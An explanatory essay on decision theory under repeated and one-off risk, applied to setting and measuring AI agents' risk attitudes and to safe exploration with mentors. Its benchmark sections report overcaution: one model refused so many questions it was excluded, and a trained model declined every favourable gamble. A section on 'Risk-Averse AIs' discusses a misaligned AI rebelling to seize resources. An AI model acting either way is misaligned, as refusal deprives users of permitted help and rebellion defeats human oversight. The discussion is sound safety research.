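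Without the assumption, expected utility can allow both of the colleague's answers. Suppose he counts each dollar below his starting wealth as a loss of $2.25, a ratio that Liu and Colman take from earlier work on loss aversion. One toss is then worth 0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 225, or −12.50. (Liu and Colman print −25, which appears to be a slip.) Two tosses are worth 0.25 × 400 + 0.5 × 100 − 0.25 × 450, or +37.50, so he should refuse one and accept two. But this holds only if he keeps measuring from the same starting wealth. If he is offered one toss a day and measures each from that morning's wealth, he will refuse all hundred.

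### Weighting the worst results

Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, which gives each improvement on the worst outcome less than its full probability, allows the colleague's answers without this kink in his utility. It gives up the independence axiom to do so. Arrange the utilities of a gamble's possible outcomes from the worst, u₁, to the best, uₙ. Then

REU = u₁ + Σ r(pⱼ) × (uⱼ − uⱼ₋₁),

where the sum runs from the second-worst outcome to the best, and pⱼ is the probability of doing at least as well as outcome j. The function r expresses the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility, and a cautious person's r(p) is lower.

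With r(x) = x², the result is the average a person would get by playing the whole gamble twice and keeping the worse outcome, because the chance that both plays reach a given level is the square of the chance that one does. The worse of two coin tosses is −$100 three times in four and +$200 one time in four, which averages −$25. The table gives the values for longer series, taking utility as equal to money.

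| Number of tosses | Expected gain | Risk-weighted value | Risk-weighted value per toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | −$25.00 | −$25.00 |
| 2 | $100 | −$12.50 | −$6.25 |
| 3 | $150 | $9.38 | $3.13 |
| 10 | $500 | $236 | $23.57 |
| 100 | $5,000 | $4,155 | $41.55 |

Thoma puts the value of a hundred tosses at about $4,005. The value is $4,155 with exact binomial probabilities, but the difference doesn't affect her argument. As the series gets longer, the value per toss approaches the expected value of $50.

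The same risk function can explain Allais's choices if utility is the square root of money in millions. Gamble A is then worth 1 and B about 0.992, while C is worth 0.012 and D 0.022. The person chooses A and D, as many people do.

### Counting the bets still to come

Thoma objects that hardly anyone faces only one gamble. Suppose the colleague can take one toss on each of a hundred days and learns the results at the end. If he is "resolute", he picks the best plan at the start and sticks to it, so he takes all hundred. If he is "sophisticated", he predicts what he will do later and treats each day's choice as a new one. He knows he will refuse the last toss, which makes the one before it effectively the last, so he refuses that too, and so on back to the first. He ends up with nothing, though on the first day he would have paid more than $4,000 for someone to force him to bet.

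Several critics of expected utility defend resolute choice for this reason. But the risk function applies to a person's total utility, so a resolute person has to consider their other risky choices along with the coin tosses. In Thoma's examples, the choice between cycling to work and taking an unreliable train depends on how many journeys the person considers together, and even on whether they include the choice of where to have lunch. If they consider together every risky choice they will ever make, they should treat small gambles almost as an expected utility maximiser would. If they may consider as many or as few as they like, the theory can support either cycling or taking the train, so it gives them little guidance.

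An AI system that follows a policy its developer fixed in advance is resolute by design. The objection therefore applies fully to it, at least if its choices are evaluated from the developer's perspective rather than a single user's. Which perspective to use is again the moral proxy problem.

Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, replies that risk-averse theories still differ from expected value in many cases that matter. His main example is a choice between two ways of giving $50 to fight trachoma, a disease that causes blindness. One charity will certainly cure one person. The other lobbies governments and has a 1% chance of curing 101 people. The second has the higher expected value, 1.01 expected cures compared with 1, but it will almost certainly achieve nothing.

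For many attitudes to risk, someone who expected to make this choice often enough should choose the lobbying charity every time. But if utility is the square root of the number of people cured, Wilkinson finds that the safe charity remains the better choice for up to 2,540 repetitions. If utility is logarithmic, it takes at least 5,060 repetitions for the lobbying charity to become the better choice, and with constant absolute risk aversion, no number is enough.

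Under Buchak's theory with squared probabilities, the formula above implies that it would take roughly 320,000 donations for the lobbying charity to beat the safe one. Wilkinson's figure of eleven can't be right, because eleven donations to the lobbying charity would have about a 90% chance of curing nobody, and their risk-weighted value is about 1.1 cures, compared with 11 for the safe charity. The larger number strengthens Wilkinson's reply, since nobody makes that many donations.

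Wilkinson finds that the theories differ in four kinds of case, one of which is strong risk aversion. They also differ when two options have the same expected value. A risk-averse person will prefer a certain cure for one person to a coin toss that cures either two people or nobody, however often the choice arises. The third case is high stakes, because no fixed number of small decisions can offset every large one, such as Harry Truman's decision to use atomic bombs or Katharine McCormick's decision to fund research on the contraceptive pill. If people are not resolute, the theories also differ near the end of life, when few decisions remain to offset the present one. An elderly philanthropist writing a will could reasonably be more cautious than a young one.

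Wilkinson argues that the theories would be worth keeping even if they disagreed only in high-stakes cases, because a wrong answer does the most harm there. That seems right. Thoma's argument is convincing for the repair crews, whose choices are small and numerous, but it does little to show that a city should treat the risk of losing its flood defences in the same way.

### The uncertainty that is already there

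In *Exceeding Expectations* (2020), the philosopher Christian Tarsney argues for something close to expected value maximisation without assuming any later choices. His argument requires only that people respect stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance for some level. Peirce's mostly red pack dominates the other. Expected utility theory and Buchak's theory both require people to respect dominance, so the argument applies to people with very different attitudes to risk.

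In Thoma's rescue case, a team can either save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. Dominance alone doesn't settle the choice, because the safe option is more likely to save at least one person, while the gamble is more likely to save at least two. But someone who cares about how many people survive overall is already uncertain about many other things that affect the total.

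Suppose that everything else will raise or lower the day's total by an unknown number of lives, and that this number follows a double exponential distribution, which is symmetrical but has fatter tails than a bell curve. If the standard deviation is at least about three lives, the rescue gamble gives a higher chance of reaching any given total. Even someone who faces the choice only once, and is as cautious as dominance allows, should then take the gamble. If the chance of saving three people is 34% instead of 50%, the gamble's advantage is much smaller, and the standard deviation must be at least about 71 lives for the same conclusion to hold.

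If the background followed a bell curve, the gamble would never dominate, because the safe option would keep a slight advantage in avoiding extremely bad totals. The background must also vary widely compared with what is at stake. The variation in a city's other fortunes may be much smaller than the damage from a failed barrier, although the fortunes of the whole world vary far more. Finally, the background must be independent of the outcome of the choice, which is doubtful if the storm that overwhelms one city's barrier also floods its neighbours.

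Some people will reject the argument's starting point. A rescuer who wants to be sure of having saved someone cares about what their own team achieves, and uncertainty about the rest of the world doesn't reduce the risk that the team saves no one. For a public authority, or an AI system acting on its behalf, the total number of survivors seems the more appropriate concern.

### How people treat single and repeated gambles

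Experiments on repetition often use a variant of Allais's choices. People choose first between a certain $60 and an 80% chance of $100, and then between a 25% chance of $60 and a 20% chance of $100. Both chances in the second choice are a quarter of those in the first. Under expected utility, someone who takes the certain $60 must value $60 at more than 0.8 times the value of $100. The same person should therefore prefer the 25% chance of $60, but many people switch to the 20% chance of $100.

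Keren and Wagenaar (1987), in *Violation of utility theory in unique and repeated gambles*, argued that violations like this in single gambles need not carry over to repeated ones. One of their choices was between a 99% chance of 100 guilders and a 50% chance of 250. DeKay, Schley and colleagues (2016) reanalysed the results in *The persistence of common-ratio effects in multiple-play decisions* and found that, in this experiment, the odds of choosing the higher expected value were 2.4 times as high for ten plays as for one. In a second experiment, with prizes of up to 12,000 guilders, the odds were 5.4 times as high for a hundred plays as for one, and the inconsistency disappeared in both experiments.

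Redelmeier and Tversky, in *On the Framing of Multiple Prospects* (1992), also found that people sometimes reject a single gamble but accept a series, as most of the participants did, according to Liu and Colman. But when the researchers singled out one gamble from a larger set, people tended to judge it on its own. In *Bracketing effects on risk tolerance* (2010), Moher and Koehler found that students invested more when they saw three identical gambles together than when they saw them one at a time, but not when the gambles differed slightly. People evidently don't naturally pool all of life's risks the way Thoma's resolute agent does.

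It also matters whether people think the results can be added up. In *When Things Don't Add Up* (2005), DeKay and Kim compared gambles whose winnings all went to one person with gambles whose winnings went to different people. They made similar comparisons with frequent-flier miles, meal tickets and medical treatment. According to the *Supplementary Materials for The Persistence of Common-Ratio Effects in Multiple-Play Decisions*, repetition made favourable gambles more attractive when gains could offset losses, but had much less effect otherwise.

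The 2016 paper by DeKay and colleagues casts doubt on how much repetition helps, even with money. In seven new studies with 2,391 participants, repetition reduced the inconsistency but did not remove it. Among participants who made both choices in the $60 and $100 problem, 56% took the certain $60 and then switched when they would play once, compared with 48% when they would play ten or a hundred times. For a similar problem with chances of 1% and 2%, the figures were 61% and 47%. Asking people to work out their likely winnings, or telling them, did not generally remove the inconsistency.

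In the first of these studies, 40 people imagined playing a hundred times, and 26 took the certain $60 each time, for a total of $6,000. The gamble would have paid $8,000 on average, with only about one chance in a million of paying less than $6,000. That choice is hard to defend under any of the theories above, unless the person is extraordinarily averse to risk. So a designer can't assume that people's answers about long series reflect a considered attitude to risk, or that people have done the arithmetic.

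### When the probabilities are unknown

All the rules so far need probabilities, and people often dislike gambles whose probabilities are unknown. Liu and Colman offered 69 students in Taiwan a choice of two urns. One contained 50 red and 50 green balls, and the other contained 100 red and green balls in an unknown mix. Correctly guessing the colour of a drawn ball paid 500 Taiwan dollars with the first urn and 600 with the second. If every mix was equally likely, the second urn also gave an even chance of winning, for a bigger prize. Yet only 32% chose it for a single draw, compared with 51% for a hundred draws.

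In the repeated version, a computer reset the mix before every draw, so favourable and unfavourable mixes would tend to average out. If the mix had stayed the same and the player had to keep naming one colour, all hundred draws would have had the same unknown chance of winning. Sea-level rise is more like the urn with a fixed mix, because even if a city builds many walls over a century, they all face the same sea.

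Suppose a city must choose the height of a sea wall without knowing the probability that the sea will rise a lot. The first two columns of numbers below show the net benefit in millions of pounds. For simplicity, the city's utility equals money.

| Option | Small rise | Large rise | Worst result | Largest regret | Lowest expected value if the chance of a large rise is 10–30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
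| Low wall | 100 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 70 |
| Medium wall | 70 | 40 | 40 | 30 | 61 |
| High wall | 50 | 60 | 50 | 50 | 51 |

Maximin chooses the option with the best worst result. Here that is the high wall, which brings at least £50 million whatever the sea does. Maximin uses no probabilities, but it also ignores every result except the worst. It would still choose the high wall if the low wall brought £10 billion after a small rise. In Peirce's puzzle, maximin ranks the two packs equally because both contain a black card.

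Under minimax regret, the city measures how far each option falls short of the best one available in the same state, then picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. The low wall is best if the rise is small, but it leaves the city £60 million worse off than the high wall would if the rise is large. The medium wall's largest shortfall is £30 million, so the city would choose the medium wall.

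The drawback of minimax regret is that an irrelevant option can change the answer. Suppose an engineer proposes a huge barrier worth nothing after a small rise and £100 million after a large one. The medium wall can now fall as much as £60 million short of the best option, and the high wall only £50 million. The rule therefore selects the high wall instead of the medium wall, although it would never select the barrier.

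Maxmin expected utility, which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out in 1989, is for cases in which the probabilities are partly known. The city works out each option's lowest expected utility across all the probabilities it considers reasonable, then chooses the option for which this is highest. If the chance of a large rise is between 10% and 30%, the low wall is worth at least 0.7 × £100 million, or £70 million, so the city chooses it.

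The result depends on the range. With the lower limit still at 10%, the medium wall becomes the best choice once the upper limit passes about 43%, and the high wall once it passes about 63%. If every probability from 0 to 100% is reasonable, the rule is the same as maximin. Someone therefore has to justify the range, since an adviser who wants a high wall can get that result by claiming to know very little about the probability.

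### Matching the rule to the choice

No rule is best for every choice. Which one makes sense depends on what the decision-maker knows about the probabilities and on whether other results can make up for a bad one.

| Condition | Suitable rule | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Known probabilities and many small, independent results that can offset one another | Expected value | Some people lose, and the gains may go to others |
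| Known probabilities and one large or permanent result | Expected utility | Someone must decide how much worse a disaster is than a setback |
| The same, where a guarantee against bad results matters in itself | Risk-weighted expected utility | The answer depends on which other choices the decision-maker counts |
| Probabilities known only within a range | Maxmin expected utility | Caution gives up some expected gain, and the range is open to manipulation |
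| No usable probabilities, and falling far behind the best option is the main worry | Minimax regret | Adding an option can reverse the choice |
| No usable probabilities, and some results are intolerable | Maximin | A small improvement in the worst case outweighs any gain elsewhere |

For a repair service, expected value is simple and hard to improve on. For a flood barrier, expected utility is a better starting point than risk-weighted expected utility, because the city can state openly how bad it considers a flood and doesn't have to decide which of its other risks to count. The city should use a range of probabilities wherever experts can't justify a single figure.

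An AI system advising the city can also calculate the probabilities at which its recommendation would change. In the example, the low wall has the highest expected value if the chance of a large rise is below about 43%, the medium wall if it is between 43% and 50%, and the high wall if it is above 50%. If every credible forecast puts the chance below 40%, the city can build the low wall without agreeing on an exact figure, unless it wants more protection against the worst case than maximising expected value provides.

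## Setting and measuring an AI model's attitude to risk

Suppose two people each ask an AI assistant to arrange a dinner. Both would enjoy a new restaurant more than twice as much as a mediocre one, but the new one takes no reservations, and they have only a 50% chance of getting a table. One would take that chance, while the other would rather be sure of a meal. An assistant that knows only their tastes and the odds can't tell which restaurant each would want it to choose. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, use a case like this to argue that an AI agent may need to take account of its user's attitude to risk as well as the user's goals.

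They think the case for copying the user's attitude to risk is strongest when the system represents the user, for instance by sending emails in the user's name. If the system is only a tool for getting good results, its developers may set or restrict its attitude themselves. Copying has limits in either case. A self-driving car shouldn't go 30 mph over the speed limit because its user likes to drive that way. Doctors don't have to order every test a very cautious patient wants, and a financial adviser doesn't have to help a client put all their savings into cryptocurrency.

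Repeated decisions make it harder for an AI assistant to copy a user's attitude to risk. Someone saving for retirement may be cautious about each investment and also about the total they will have at 65. If the assistant picks the safe investment every time, the total will almost certainly be much smaller than if it had included some riskier ones. The assistant has to know which kind of caution matters more to the user.

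The economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury measured people's attitudes to risk with a list of ten choices between two options. Option A pays $2.00 or $1.60, and option B pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize is the same for both options and rises from 10% to 100% down the list. Someone who maximizes expected value picks A four times and then switches to B, while a more cautious person switches later. Depending on the condition, 56% to 81% of participants were risk-averse.

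### One number for caution

To give a machine an attitude like this, a designer needs a formula. Constant absolute risk aversion has a single adjustable number, the coefficient α:

u(x) = −e^(−αx),

where x is a gain or loss in dollars. A higher α means more caution. The person's existing wealth makes no difference to which gambles they accept. The certainty equivalent of a gamble X, meaning the sure amount that is exactly as good as the gamble, is

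CE(X) = −(1/α) × ln E[e^(−αX)],

where E stands for the average over the possible results. Take an even chance of $100 or nothing, with α = 0.01. The average is 0.5 × e⁻¹ + 0.5 × 1, or 0.684, and −100 × ln 0.684 is about $38. This agent would take the gamble over a sure $37 but not over a sure $39.

For two independent gambles X and Y, the average of e^(−α(X+Y)) is the average of e^(−αX) times the average of e^(−αY). Taking the logarithm turns that product into a sum, so the certainty equivalents add. Samuelson's colleague refused an even bet to win $200 or lose $100. This agent values that bet at about −$36 and a hundred of them at about −$3,550, despite their expected gain of $5,000.

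An agent that refuses one such bet therefore refuses any number of them. If α is below about 0.0048, the agent accepts one toss and every longer series, and if α is above that, it refuses them all. No value of α produces the colleague's two answers, but risk-weighted expected utility can.

This is an advantage for a designer because, if the bets are independent and their results add up, a user who considers one bet and a developer who considers 100,000 will agree, provided they use the same coefficient. The user and developer may disagree if the bets are correlated. For example, if all hundred bets depend on the same toss, together they are worth about −$9,930.

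The coefficient also has to suit the size of the stakes. For the damp patch with a 10% chance of causing £5,000 of damage, the expected damage is £500. With α at 0.01 per pound, the city would pay up to £4,770 to remove that risk, and would send a £200 crew to practically every damp patch. With α at 0.0001, it would pay up to about £629, which is more reasonable. Neither coefficient would suit a flood barrier, where the losses could run to billions.

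### Why a cautious AI might be safer

Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill argue in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) for training AI systems to be risk-averse about resources such as money. They are mainly concerned about a misaligned AI, one with goals its developers didn't intend, that has some chance of seizing enormous resources by rebelling. If it cares only about expected resources, nobody could afford to pay it not to rebel. A sufficiently risk-averse AI would rather take a modest payment it is likely to receive than rebel.

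With α at 0.01, an even chance of any sum, however large, is worth less than $70 if failure brings nothing, and a 99% chance is worth less than $461. Because the values of independent gambles add up, repeated attempts don't become attractive when a single one isn't. This additivity makes the formula a poor guide for repair crews, but it is useful here.

All this assumes that the training works. In a discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, one of its authors was unsure whether anyone could make superintelligent systems reliably risk-averse, especially in situations far from their training, but thought the chances were good enough to justify trying.

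### Training the attitude into a model

Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that caution learned on small bets partly carries over to enormous ones when a model learns by imitating worked answers. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) repeated Zhang and colleagues' methods on four newer models. After imitation training on low-stakes bets, the largest model, Gemma-4-31B, made the choice that α = 0.01 requires in 59% of medium-stakes questions but only 34% of those with astronomical stakes. When 300 of the 1,000 training questions had two or more options exactly tied for best, the figures were 90% and 87%. Neither version of the training had much effect on another model, Qwen3.8-27B.

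Dhoot and colleagues also tried writing a "constitution", a list of 8 to 13 first-person statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", along with the formula and a default α of 0.01. One copy of the model, the teacher, had this text in its prompt. A second copy, without the text, wrote answers to 960 open-ended situations, such as whether to leave a secure job for a better-paid one. Training then shifted the second copy's word probabilities towards the teacher's. None of the situations was a menu of bets with numerical probabilities, so the main test used a format the training had not covered.

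The table gives the percentage of choices that matched the formula. The baselines are the two kinds of imitation training and a third method, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The new formats include decisions placed inside a longer document and probabilities written in words. In the last column, the right answer was always to take a favourable gamble, and before training all four models did so every time.

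| Model | Menus, before training | Menus, constitution | Menus, best baseline | New formats, constitution | New formats, best baseline | Favourable gambles taken, constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44% | 54% | 69% | 89% | 57% | 97% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10% | 86% | 66% | 77% | 85% | 59% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19% | 39% | 43% | 95% | 50% | 98% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 14% | 91% | 89% | 75% | 83% | 0% |

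The constitution did better than the baselines on menus for the Gemma models and on new formats for the Qwen models. The comparison somewhat favours the constitution, since the researchers used the best of twelve constitutions for each model but ran each baseline only once. One possible reason the Qwen models improved is that the researchers told models to think briefly in the menu test but left them free to write out long calculations in the new formats.

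Gemma-4-31B had the highest score on menus but turned down every favourable gamble in the last test, so a developer who looked only at the menu scores would have picked the wrong model. When the researchers asked it to divide a budget, it was too cautious on every question and typically put nothing into the gamble, although the right share ranged from 8% to 69%. It usually answered without calculating, and seems to have learned to avoid gambles in these formats rather than weigh them.

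The original benchmark has its own test for over-caution, but a wrong answer there can be hard to interpret. In one question, the option counted as too cautious also has the higher expected value ($1,670 against $614), so a model that ignored risk altogether would choose it too.

The constitution limits the model's caution to its own resources and allows a user to ask for the highest expected value instead. The best version of Gemma-4-31B became much more cautious with its own computing time but hardly changed when the money belonged to a user. Dhoot and colleagues count this as weak transfer, but the model was arguably following the constitution. When a system advises a city, the city's attitude to risk matters more than the system's.

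Training also made the models more likely to choose immediate rewards. On multiple-choice questions, the average rate of choosing them across the twelve constitutions rose from 7% to 26% for Gemma-4-31B and from 33% to 72% for Qwen3.8-27B. It also rose for the other two models. The training method may explain part of the increase for Qwen3.8-27B, because training it to be the curator of a small-town mineral museum raised the rate to 53%. The same character produced no similar increase in Gemma-4-31B. A preference for immediate rewards would be a serious fault in a system that advises on flood defences, whose benefits may take decades to arrive.

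### How current models behave without such training

Holt and Laury's method also works on models. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) gave models a choice between a sure amount of 5 to 15 tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. They asked each question 50 times and estimated the sure amount at which a model would choose each option half the time. For a risk-neutral model, this estimate was about 9.5 because the amounts were whole numbers.

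OpenAI's models have moved towards that figure. GPT-4.1's estimate was 7.57, while GPT-5.1's was 9.29 and GPT-5.6's was 9.49. Most newer models also gave nearly the same answer however the researchers worded the question. Claude Opus 5's answers varied the most among four leading models (the paper's text has this the wrong way round, but its figures are clear).

The older models could usually work out the expected value too, but they more often decided against it because of details of the situation. The share of GPT's answers that ignored the situation entirely rose from 35% to 93% between GPT-4o and GPT-5.6. Ignoring the situation makes a model more predictable, but it could be dangerous if the details include a permanent loss that the numbers don't include.

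The apparent neutrality didn't hold at every scale. In a separate test, the researchers offered models gambles with an even chance of paying 50% more or 50% less than the expected value, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. The discount is how far a model's certainty equivalent fell below the expected value.

| Model | Discount at $10 | Discount at $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 0% | About 8% |
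| Claude Opus 5 | About 5% | About 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | About 5% | About 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | About 10% | About 24% |

Two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of neutral throughout. An agent with α fixed at 0.01 would increase its discount from about 1% to 50%, so the leading models' caution grows much more slowly than the formula implies. Testing the leading models with small sums would still give a misleading picture of how they would manage a pension fund.

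Some models also valued a gamble differently depending on who would benefit. Kimi K3 valued the token gamble at 9.60 for itself and 7.76 for a person, and Claude Opus 5 at 9.10 and 7.98. GPT-5.6 Sol made no distinction. In thirteen realistic situations, most models were close to risk-neutral, but Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six. Its successor, Opus 5.5, refused so many questions that the researchers left it out of the analysis. In one situation, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first.

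Irreversible consequences had a more consistent effect. When a bad result would close a bridge or lead to the seizure of a bank, rewording the question moved cautious models' switching point by 1% to 6% of the range on offer, compared with 15% to 24% when a bad result was only a lower number. Mikaelson and colleagues tentatively suggest that some models treat the threshold for such an outcome as a line they must never risk crossing. If so, these models already reason differently about irreversible losses, but with a fixed rule that may be too cautious when the chance of disaster is tiny. The benchmark can't test this, because all its gambles have even odds.

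### Telling a model how often it will play

Mikaelson and colleagues gave models no indication of whether there would be future rounds. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, specified the number of plays. They used the St. Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if the first toss lands heads and doubles with each further toss. Each possible number of tosses adds $1 to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite, but people will pay only a small amount to play. Most of the 28 models also bid modestly, with a median of $10 or $20 depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed in the answers.

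Another version had 100 plays and a $100 cap, and about half the models followed the cap. This doesn't show how they respond to repetition, because the cap may have suggested the answer. The game is also a poor test of repetition, since 100 plays are far too few for its average to settle. Someone who paid $100 a play would lose money over the series more than 98% of the time.

A better test would use the $200 and $100 coin toss and tell the model that it will play once, three times or a hundred times. The model would choose once, at the start, between the whole series and a sure amount per toss. It should not see results along the way, because seeing them can itself change a model's behaviour. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025), some models made it their goal after a loss to win the money back, and raised their bets sharply.

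However many tosses there are, a model that maximises expected value would value each one at $50, and a model with constant absolute risk aversion (α = 0.01) would value each at about −$36. If the value per toss rises with the number of tosses, the model is giving weight to repetition itself, as Samuelson's colleague did.

A hundred tosses put more money at stake than one, and larger stakes make many models more cautious, so the test would also need a single toss that wins $20,000 or loses $10,000 for comparison. Another version could tell the model that a hundred copies of it will each play once for the same owner. The model should then answer as it does for a hundred tosses of its own, unless it considers only its own conversation.

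## Learning by trial when some mistakes are permanent

Samuelson's colleague would learn nothing useful from his hundred coin tosses, because he already knows the odds. When the odds are unknown, an early attempt brings a payoff and also information that can guide later choices. Repetition can then make an option worth trying even for someone who is indifferent to risk.

Suppose an untried option yields 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and its chance of success is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A safe option always yields 0.55. Someone who will choose only once should take the safe option, because the untried one yields 0.50 on average.

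With two rounds, the person can try the untested option first and then decide. After s successes and f failures, its estimated chance of success is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2), which is 2/3 after one success and 1/3 after one failure. The person should therefore stay with it after a success and switch to the safe option after a failure. This plan is worth

0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 1.108,

compared with 1.100 for choosing the safe option twice. The trial costs 0.050 in the first round and gains 0.058 in the second. The gain depends on getting the first result before the second choice. If the result comes later, the best plan that includes a trial is worth only 1.050.

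If a failure instead prevents the second round, the last term disappears and trying first is worth only 0.833, much less than the safe option.

The difference between the two cases grows with more rounds. Over ten rounds, a person could try the untested option once, then keep using it if it works and drop it for good if it fails. Even this crude plan is worth about 5.98, compared with 5.50 for the safe option. But if a failure ends everything, the best plan that starts with a trial is worth about 3.03, because failing in the first round now forfeits nine later rounds instead of one.

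### The Gittins index

With several untested options, this becomes the "multi-armed bandit" problem, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines. According to *Multi-Armed Bandits, Gittins Index, and Its Calculation* (Chakravorty and Mahajan, 2014), people long considered it unsolvable. In the 1970s, John Gittins and a colleague found the best strategy for the case where play continues indefinitely and each round counts for a fixed fraction of the one before. The player calculates a number for each option, called its Gittins index, and always plays the option with the highest one.

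An option's index is the sure payoff per round that would leave a person indifferent between starting with that option, while free to switch later, and taking the sure payoff for ever. Weber, in *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, writes it as the highest value, over all rules for when to stop, of

(expected discounted reward before stopping) ÷ (expected discounted time before stopping).

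For the untested option above, Weber's table gives 0.7029 when each round counts for 0.9 of the one before. So the option is worth trying even over a safe one that yields 0.70 every time. A glossary page, *Gittens Index* (2019), reproduces Gittins's figure of 0.6211 for a fraction of 0.75. By a rule of thumb in Goodman (2009), *Lecture 5*, fractions of 0.9 and 0.75 correspond to planning for about ten rounds and about four. The table adds the equivalent figures for one, two and three rounds.

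| Rounds the person plans for | Highest sure payoff at which a first try is still worthwhile |
|---|---|
| One | 0.500 |
| Two | 0.556 |
| Three | 0.591 |
| About four (each counts for 0.75 of the one before) | 0.621 |
| About ten (each counts for 0.9 of the one before) | 0.703 |

The index can be higher for an option that looks worse. Suppose one drug has cured one patient out of three and another has cured five out of eleven. Starting from the uniform assumption, their estimated chances of success are 40% and 46%. (Weber's slides give 43% and 47%, apparently by counting the starting assumption twice.) But with a discount factor of 0.9, the first drug has the slightly higher index, 0.5163 against 0.5156, because another trial of it would reveal more. *Structural Properties of Bayesian Bandits with Exponential Family Distributions* (2011) notes that Gittins and Wang proved a related result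 for some standard cases: if two options have the same immediate payoff, the less familiar one has the higher index.

Scully and Terenin (2025) point out in *The Gittins Index* that the theorem covers a limited range of problems. One condition is that an option doesn't change while it isn't being chosen. Chakravorty and Mahajan explain that this makes decisions revocable, so a doctor who gives one drug today can still give the other tomorrow. That is true of the trial as a whole, but not of a patient who dies after taking the wrong drug. Only later patients benefit from the information gained from that death.

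*A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices* (2019) proves, for one standard type of bandit, that as a learner becomes more patient, the Gittins index approaches the highest average payoff that is still plausible given the results so far. A very patient learner therefore treats an unfamiliar option as if it were about as good as it could reasonably be, and tries it to find out. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, object that this optimism makes sense only if later gains can make up for early mistakes.

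### Regret and recoverable errors

Learning theorists usually judge a learner by its regret, which is the total reward a reference policy would have earned over T rounds minus the learner's total. (In the sea-wall example, regret was the shortfall from a single choice.) A good algorithm has "sublinear" regret, which grows more slowly than T, so the average regret per round falls towards zero.

A typical bound on regret is proportional to √T, where T is the number of rounds. If the constant is 1 and a learner can lose at most 1 in any round, the average regret is at most 0.1 over 100 rounds and 0.001 over a million. Such a bound allows a learner to make many mistakes early on, as long as there are enough later rounds to bring the average down.

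Liaw and Plaut point out that nearly all of these results assume the learner can recover from every error. In bandit problems, it is enough to assume that rewards are bounded, so that no single try can do too much harm. In a Markov decision process (MDP), each action also affects the situation the agent faces next, so researchers usually assume either that the agent returns to the start after each "episode" or that it can always get from any situation to any other.

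A result in *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) illustrates how much the resets matter. Some actions are invalid, and choosing one ends the episode with no reward. The learner doesn't know in advance which actions are valid. Over T episodes of H steps each, in the worst case, any learner has an expected regret of at least

(H/4) × min(T, d − 1),

where d − 1 is the number of possible first actions. With 20 such actions and 100 steps per episode, at a reward of 1 per step, the learner must expect to lose at least 500. Over 10,000 episodes, that is 0.05% of the available reward. If there is only one episode, the minimum expected loss is 25 out of 100, and no later episode can make up for it.

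### Heaven or Hell

Without resets, a learner may have no reliable way to avoid a permanent mistake. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Heaven or Hell" problem with two actions. One leads to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever, and the agent cannot tell which is which.

Suppose Heaven gives a reward of 1 per round, Hell gives 0, and rewards start in the second round. An agent that picks at random has an expected regret of (T − 1)/2 over T rounds. An agent with a fixed preference for one action does no better in the worst case, since that action may be the one that leads to Hell. So no learner can guarantee more than half the available reward on average, however large T is. Trying an action reveals where it leads, but by then the agent can't use the information.

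Some definitions of regret understate the harm of a permanent mistake. If the agent is compared only with a policy that starts from the agent's current state, it has no further regret once it is in Hell, because every action there is equally bad. Plaut and colleagues instead let the agent and the reference policy each follow their own path from the beginning, so an agent in Hell has a regret of T − 1 if the reference policy went to Heaven.

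An agent facing the Heaven or Hell problem can still choose reasonably, even though it can't be guaranteed to choose correctly. If good evidence suggests that one action has a 99% chance of leading to Heaven, the agent should take it. But it has to get that evidence without trying the actions, for example from a simulation, from someone else's experience or, for some questions, by waiting.

### Asking a mentor

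*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) describes an agent that gets its evidence from a mentor, such as a doctor who supervises an AI doctor or a human driver who can take over a robotic vehicle. At each of T steps, the agent sees a situation and either chooses an action or asks the mentor. If it asks, it learns what the mentor would do and does that.

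The payoff at each step is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened so far. The product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole period. The agent never sees the payoffs, because in real life people see whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was. Regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole period minus the agent's.

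The aim is for both the total regret and the share of steps at which the agent asks for help to approach zero as the number of steps, T, grows. It would not be enough for the average regret per step to approach zero, because small risks add up. For example, when T is 10,000, a risk of 1/√T per step is 1%, but a catastrophe at some point in those 10,000 steps is practically certain.

To ask less often, the agent has to apply old advice to new situations. Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume what they call local generalization. If the mentor's advice for situation x′ is used in situation x, the chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from what the mentor's advice for x would give by at most

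L × (distance between x and x′),

where L is a constant. The 2025 paper gives the example of two spots on X-rays, one 3 mm wide and the other 3.1 mm, which probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If L were 0.02 per millimetre, using the advice for the first spot on the second would cost at most 0.002 in the chance of avoiding catastrophe. If the danger really does jump at 3 mm, width alone is a bad measure of similarity.

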